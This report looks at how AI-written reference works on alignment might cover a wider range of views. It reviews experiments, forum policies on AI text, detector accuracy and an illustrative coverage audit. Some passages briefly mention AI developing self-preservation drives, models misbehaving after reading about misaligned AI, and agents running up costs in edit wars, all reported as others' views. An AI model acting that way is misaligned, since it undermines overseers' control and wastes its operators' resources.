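AI-written references could probably widen the range of views on alignment, but only if someone makes sure they include neglected views. In experiments on other subjects, AI text led people to raise more arguments. The clearest evidence comes from a program that worked from a list of arguments collected from experts. Nobody seems to have tested whether a whole AI-written reference work can do the same, so the evidence for most remedies comes from similar tasks.

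### What AI-written references could add

Volunteers write about what interests them, and few would spend a weekend writing a fair account of a position they think is wrong or that has only a handful of supporters. Gooen estimated that a basic AI-written page costs $3 to $6, so an editor could get pages on 50 minor objections for $150 to $300. A model can also translate arguments made only in Chinese or German, and search forum threads that hardly anyone has time to read.

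For example, a commenter on *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a LessWrong essay about AI writing, says in passing that AI will by default kill everyone within 100 years. Someone searching for that position would have no reason to look there, but a model that read every thread could find the comment and record who made it.

*The case for an online encyclopedia managed by AI agents* suggests another benefit. If AI agents constantly edited a public encyclopedia, people could watch them and investigate a sudden burst of edits on a dangerous subject. The paper also warns that the agents might run up huge bills in pointless edit wars.

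### Experiments that broadened discussion

The test closest to the subject of AI risk, *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025), was about AI in health care. The researchers asked 66 European experts for their views and listed the distinct arguments. Groups of four or five people then discussed the subject online for ten minutes. After 2, 5 and 8 minutes, a bot compared the conversation with the list, chose a missing argument at random and asked whether the group had considered it.

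| Average number of distinct arguments per group | First experiment (1,786 people) | Second experiment (2,611 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Bot called "Moderator" | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Bot called "AI Moderator" | not tested | 16.6 |

The bot made three suggestions, and groups raised one or two more arguments than they would have without it. Some people may just have been responding to the suggestions, but they were still discussing arguments the group had missed. Telling people the moderator was an AI made no statistically significant difference. When the bot posed as an ordinary participant, its effect was clear only in the first experiment.

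In most versions of the second experiment, people felt that discussions with the bot were less representative, even though they contained more arguments. Readers' impressions of balance may therefore be a poor guide to coverage.

AI can also encourage variety even when its own text is narrow. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), simulated AI discussions were much less varied than the Reddit discussions they were based on. But when AI agents joined discussions among 221 students, the students' own posts became more varied, and their average similarity fell from 0.40 to about 0.30. The share of students who received no reply also fell, from 63% to between 21% and 27%, and the extra replies may have led people on to new subjects. The study had only nine discussion threads and measured similarity of meaning instead of counting arguments. Unlike these agents,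 an article can't reply to its readers, though a chatbot like Stampy can.

*AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026) also found that people who had to use AI considered more perspectives, but the study had only 29 participants.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine helps groups who disagree to write a statement they can accept. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who studied how people reach agreement through discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

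1. Each person writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the rankings to choose the best ones.
4. People vote on these and criticize the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write new statements, and people vote again.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original experiments had 5,734 participants. *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that people preferred the AI's statements to human mediators' in 56% of cases. The AI's statements were better at presenting the majority position, but not significantly better at including the minority's. At first the system weighted each side in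 proportion to its size, but after the criticisms it gave minorities more than their proportional weight.

People's opinions also moved closer together. That may be a good result for a group that has to make a decision, but a reference work needs to explain the disagreement. If half the researchers in a group expect disaster and half don't, the winning statement might be that developers should test their systems more carefully. Everyone could accept that, but readers wouldn't learn why the researchers disagree. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from a critic named Volpe, who argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

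Other tools keep the disagreement visible. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Pol.is, which groups people by how they vote on one another's statements, and a method for choosing a set of statements that represents a group's opinions proportionally. Either would suit an encyclopedia better than a tool that produces a single agreed statement.

### Choosing positions and sources

An editor could ask people from every camp in alignment for their arguments, record who holds each one, and have the model cover the whole list, as Vuk and colleagues did for health care. Whoever compiled the list, rather than the model, would then decide which positions to include. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that anyone who claims to represent a range of opinion must state whose opinions count. A long list compiled only from LessWrong users could still leave out the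 views of most AI ethics researchers.

Simulating supporters of a view would be cheaper than recruiting real ones. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), giving models personas made their book reviews cover more of the topics in human reviews, up to 98% for one model. But two reviewers can discuss the same topic and disagree completely about it. Simulated supporters could suggest views for the list, but an editor would then have to find a real person who holds each one.

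The editor should also avoid telling the model their own beliefs. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer of the claims people make when told what the user believed. An instruction to represent the median longtermist, like the Longterm Wiki's, might have a similar effect.

Writing from original sources prevents arguments from being lost through repeated summarizing. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems passed along a balanced text on data privacy about 100 times, and readers' average agreement that it presented several perspectives fairly fell from 5.90 to 4.85. Few articles would go through so many retellings, but the result is a reason to cite a critic's own paper instead of a summary of it.

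Retrieval can make a model's claims more varied, but it also misses sources. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) found that research tools from Google and OpenAI did poorly at identifying the more valuable papers, and that Google's often didn't name sources it had used. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) found that the same tool cited different papers each time it was given the same request, and that combining several runs roughly doubled the number of papers found. Both tests are more than a year old, but repeating a search is still an easy precaution, and searching separately for each position on the list would probably help too.

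### Combining models

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how much combining models widens the range of views covered. They asked 1,208 Americans for their opinions on political and personal questions, then had them rate how well answers by eight models represented those opinions. They grouped the participants by viewpoint and counted a viewpoint as covered by a model if its group rated that model's answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. A single model covered 39% of the viewpoints on average, while 69% were covered by at least one of the eight.

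Kim and colleagues also found that pooling essays from different models raised coverage. Eight drafts of a basic page would cost $24 to $48, and combining them would take further work. Gooen's proposal for "opinion fuzzing", described on QURI's blog, would vary the prompts and simulated perspectives as well as the models, but it has not been tested.

Nobody seems to have tested whether publishing the differences between models' answers helps readers. It could mislead them about alignment, because the models' extinction estimates are so similar that readers might think researchers also agree closely. Each model's output should therefore describe what people believe rather than give the model's own answer.

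Asking for a neutral article isn't enough to widen the range of views. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, the models that covered more viewpoints tended to be rated as more politically slanted by people in another study. The comparison involved only seven models, but a bland answer can easily seem neutral because it leaves out minority views.

### Checking by people who hold the view

A supporter of a position is likely to notice when a summary weakens it. The best evidence for having supporters check summaries comes from the Habermas Machine, whose participants approved of the group statements more after the system had used their criticisms. But they were revising a statement they all had to accept. Nobody seems to have tested the method on an encyclopedia article, where people would check summaries of rival positions.

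Having supporters of each position check an article would also cost far more than writing it. If three supporters of each of ten positions spent half an hour on an article and charged $100 an hour, the check would cost $1,500, at least 50 times Gooen's estimate for a better page. Some supporters would ask for a more flattering account instead of a fairer one, so an editor should also show the summary to critics of the position and keep the final decision.

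Stating a reference work's viewpoint, as the Longterm Wiki does, takes almost no effort, but it doesn't supply the missing arguments. It may also do little to protect readers, since warnings about a biased writing assistant did not reduce the assistant's influence. The effect of such statements on readers of reference works is untested.

### Forum rules on AI text

LessWrong and the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, host much of the writing that a reference work on alignment would need to draw on. Both have rules intended to show readers which posts AI wrote.

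LessWrong used to tell authors to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted writing and to avoid the usual style of an AI assistant. The moderators concluded that this amounted to a ban, which they enforced inconsistently. Under the 2026 policy, authors must put AI text in marked blocks that name the model. The rule also covers human text that a model has substantially revised and AI text that a person has revised. Lightly edited human text and human writing based on AI research can stay outside the blocks. Software automatically rejects posts whose unmarked text looks too much like AI writing.

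The policy draws on the essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. A person who makes a claim puts some of their reputation at risk and can answer questions about it, so others can learn over time how far to trust them. The essay argues that AI text has no such person behind it, and that "unsourced claims masquerade as consensus". The moderators say the rule applies whether or not models have minds, because either way the author is presenting someone else's words as their own.

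This argument is strong against an extinction estimate that Claude made up, but weaker against an article that reports what named people believe and links to where they said it, since readers can question those people. But the model would still choose which people to include, and no one would have vouched for that choice.

Neel Nanda, who writes about interpretability research, objected that the rule treats many kinds of AI help alike. He often dictates a full draft, has Gemini clean it up, and then edits the result. He expected readers to take a marked block as a sign of low quality, and said that under such a rule he would have either broken it or published several of his popular posts elsewhere. Moderators replied that light editing of dictated text was fine and that the detector hadn't flagged his posts. Their reply was reasonable, but it suggests that authors may have to ask a moderator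 what the written rule means.

The EA Forum (2026) first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some authors who had used it only for research, or not at all, added unnecessary notices, while low-effort AI posts opened with claims that the author had substantially edited them. On 3 July 2026, the forum replaced these notices with automatic labels based on a detector called Pangram: "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". Posts that score low get no label, and the moderators set the thresholds so that this includes some posts with a little AI text. Authors can dispute a label.

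One commenter objected that the labels depend on who chose the words rather than who did the thinking. Someone who checked every claim and had a model polish the prose could get a label, while someone who reworded a chatbot's arguments would not. LessWrong's rule and Wikipedia's bans have the same gap.

Detectors of AI-written text are good but imperfect. Epoch AI tested three of them, using the versions available in June 2026. One, Pangram, flagged none of 495 human passages and caught all 297 AI passages written from basic prompts. When models imitated a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10% of the AI passages overall and 25% in scientific writing, which is probably the genre closest to a technical alignment post.

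The test found no false alarms in 495 passages, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (3 ÷ 495), so a forum with 1,000 human-written posts might mislabel a few. The human passages were also by well-known writers from before ChatGPT, so the test didn't cover people who use AI to correct their English. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found Pangram the most accurate of four detectors, but warned that permitted help such as grammar correction can be hard to distinguish from other uses.

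Rules against AI text may burden new writers most. The LessWrong page on the earlier policy says that first-time writers can't use any AI text. In *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?*, a user explained that many people write their own drafts and use a model only to make the English clear. On the EA Forum, midtermist12 complained that readers had judged a post more harshly because it seemed AI-written, and worried that people with little time would stop contributing. If the people who stop hold unusual views, the forums lose some variety of opinion. But without the rules, AI text could make posts more alike or drive away readers. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

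### A coverage audit

An editor can check an article's range of views by comparing the article with a list of positions that people hold. The ten positions in the table come from human sources, but the three articles and their scores are invented. P means the article includes the position, F means the position's supporters think the summary is fair, and A means the article names someone who holds the position and cites where they say so.

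| Position and source | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will by default kill everyone (LessWrong commenter) | P, F | P, F, A | P |
| Advanced AI will develop drives such as self-preservation (experts in Field's survey) | P, F, A | P, F, A | P, F |
| People can turn off any AI system that misbehaves (other experts in Field's survey) | P | – | P |
| Human-level AI is far off (sceptics in Wikipedia's article) | P, F, A | P, F | – |
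| Alignment will not be hard (sceptics in Wikipedia's article) | – | P | – |
| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms (critics in Scientific American) | P, A | P, F, A | P |
| Alignment includes preventing harmful social trends (a meaning described by Jha and colleagues) | – | – | – |
| Policymakers should prepare for loss of control despite the uncertainty (Bengio and colleagues) | P, F, A | P, F, A | P, F, A |
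| Post-training matters more than what a model reads in pretraining (AI Futures Project) | – | – | – |
| Reading about misaligned AI can make models misbehave (Alexander Turner) | – | – | – |

Article 1 contains six of the ten positions, so its coverage is 60%. Only three positions pass all three tests, for a stricter score of 30%. All three articles omit the same three positions, so their combined coverage is 70%. If each article's omissions were random, the chance that all three would omit three or more of the same positions would be only about 1%.

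That wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, because the missing positions may be less well known. The editor should score human-written articles the same way. If those include the missing positions, the AI-written articles probably share a blind spot. If they don't, the gap may come from the published literature or from the limits of an introductory article.

People who don't know which articles are AI-written should do the final scoring. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text and misread concessions. A model might count "critics have a point, but the danger is clear" as a fair account of the critics' position. Automatic scoring could still help with early drafts, since Poole-Dayan and colleagues' automated method ranked models in nearly the same order as people did.

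The wording of the fairness question matters too. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the original scoring question was whether a whole answer represented a person's view. An article that covered ten opposing positions could fail that test with everyone. The revised question is whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view, which suits a reference work much better.

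Choosing how to weight the positions is harder. In one of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' examples, an answer about gun control covers two of six viewpoints, so it scores 33% if the viewpoints count equally. Weighting by popularity doubles the score, because about 66% of participants held one of those two. Nobody has a reliable count of how many researchers hold each position on alignment, so an audit should start with equal weights and show the full table.

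The scorers should also note any position in an article that isn't on the list, then look for someone who holds it. If they find someone, the list was incomplete and every article needs rescoring. If they don't, the model may have invented the position. With only ten positions, another editor's list could change which article scores best, so someone from a different camp should draw up a second list and repeat the audit.
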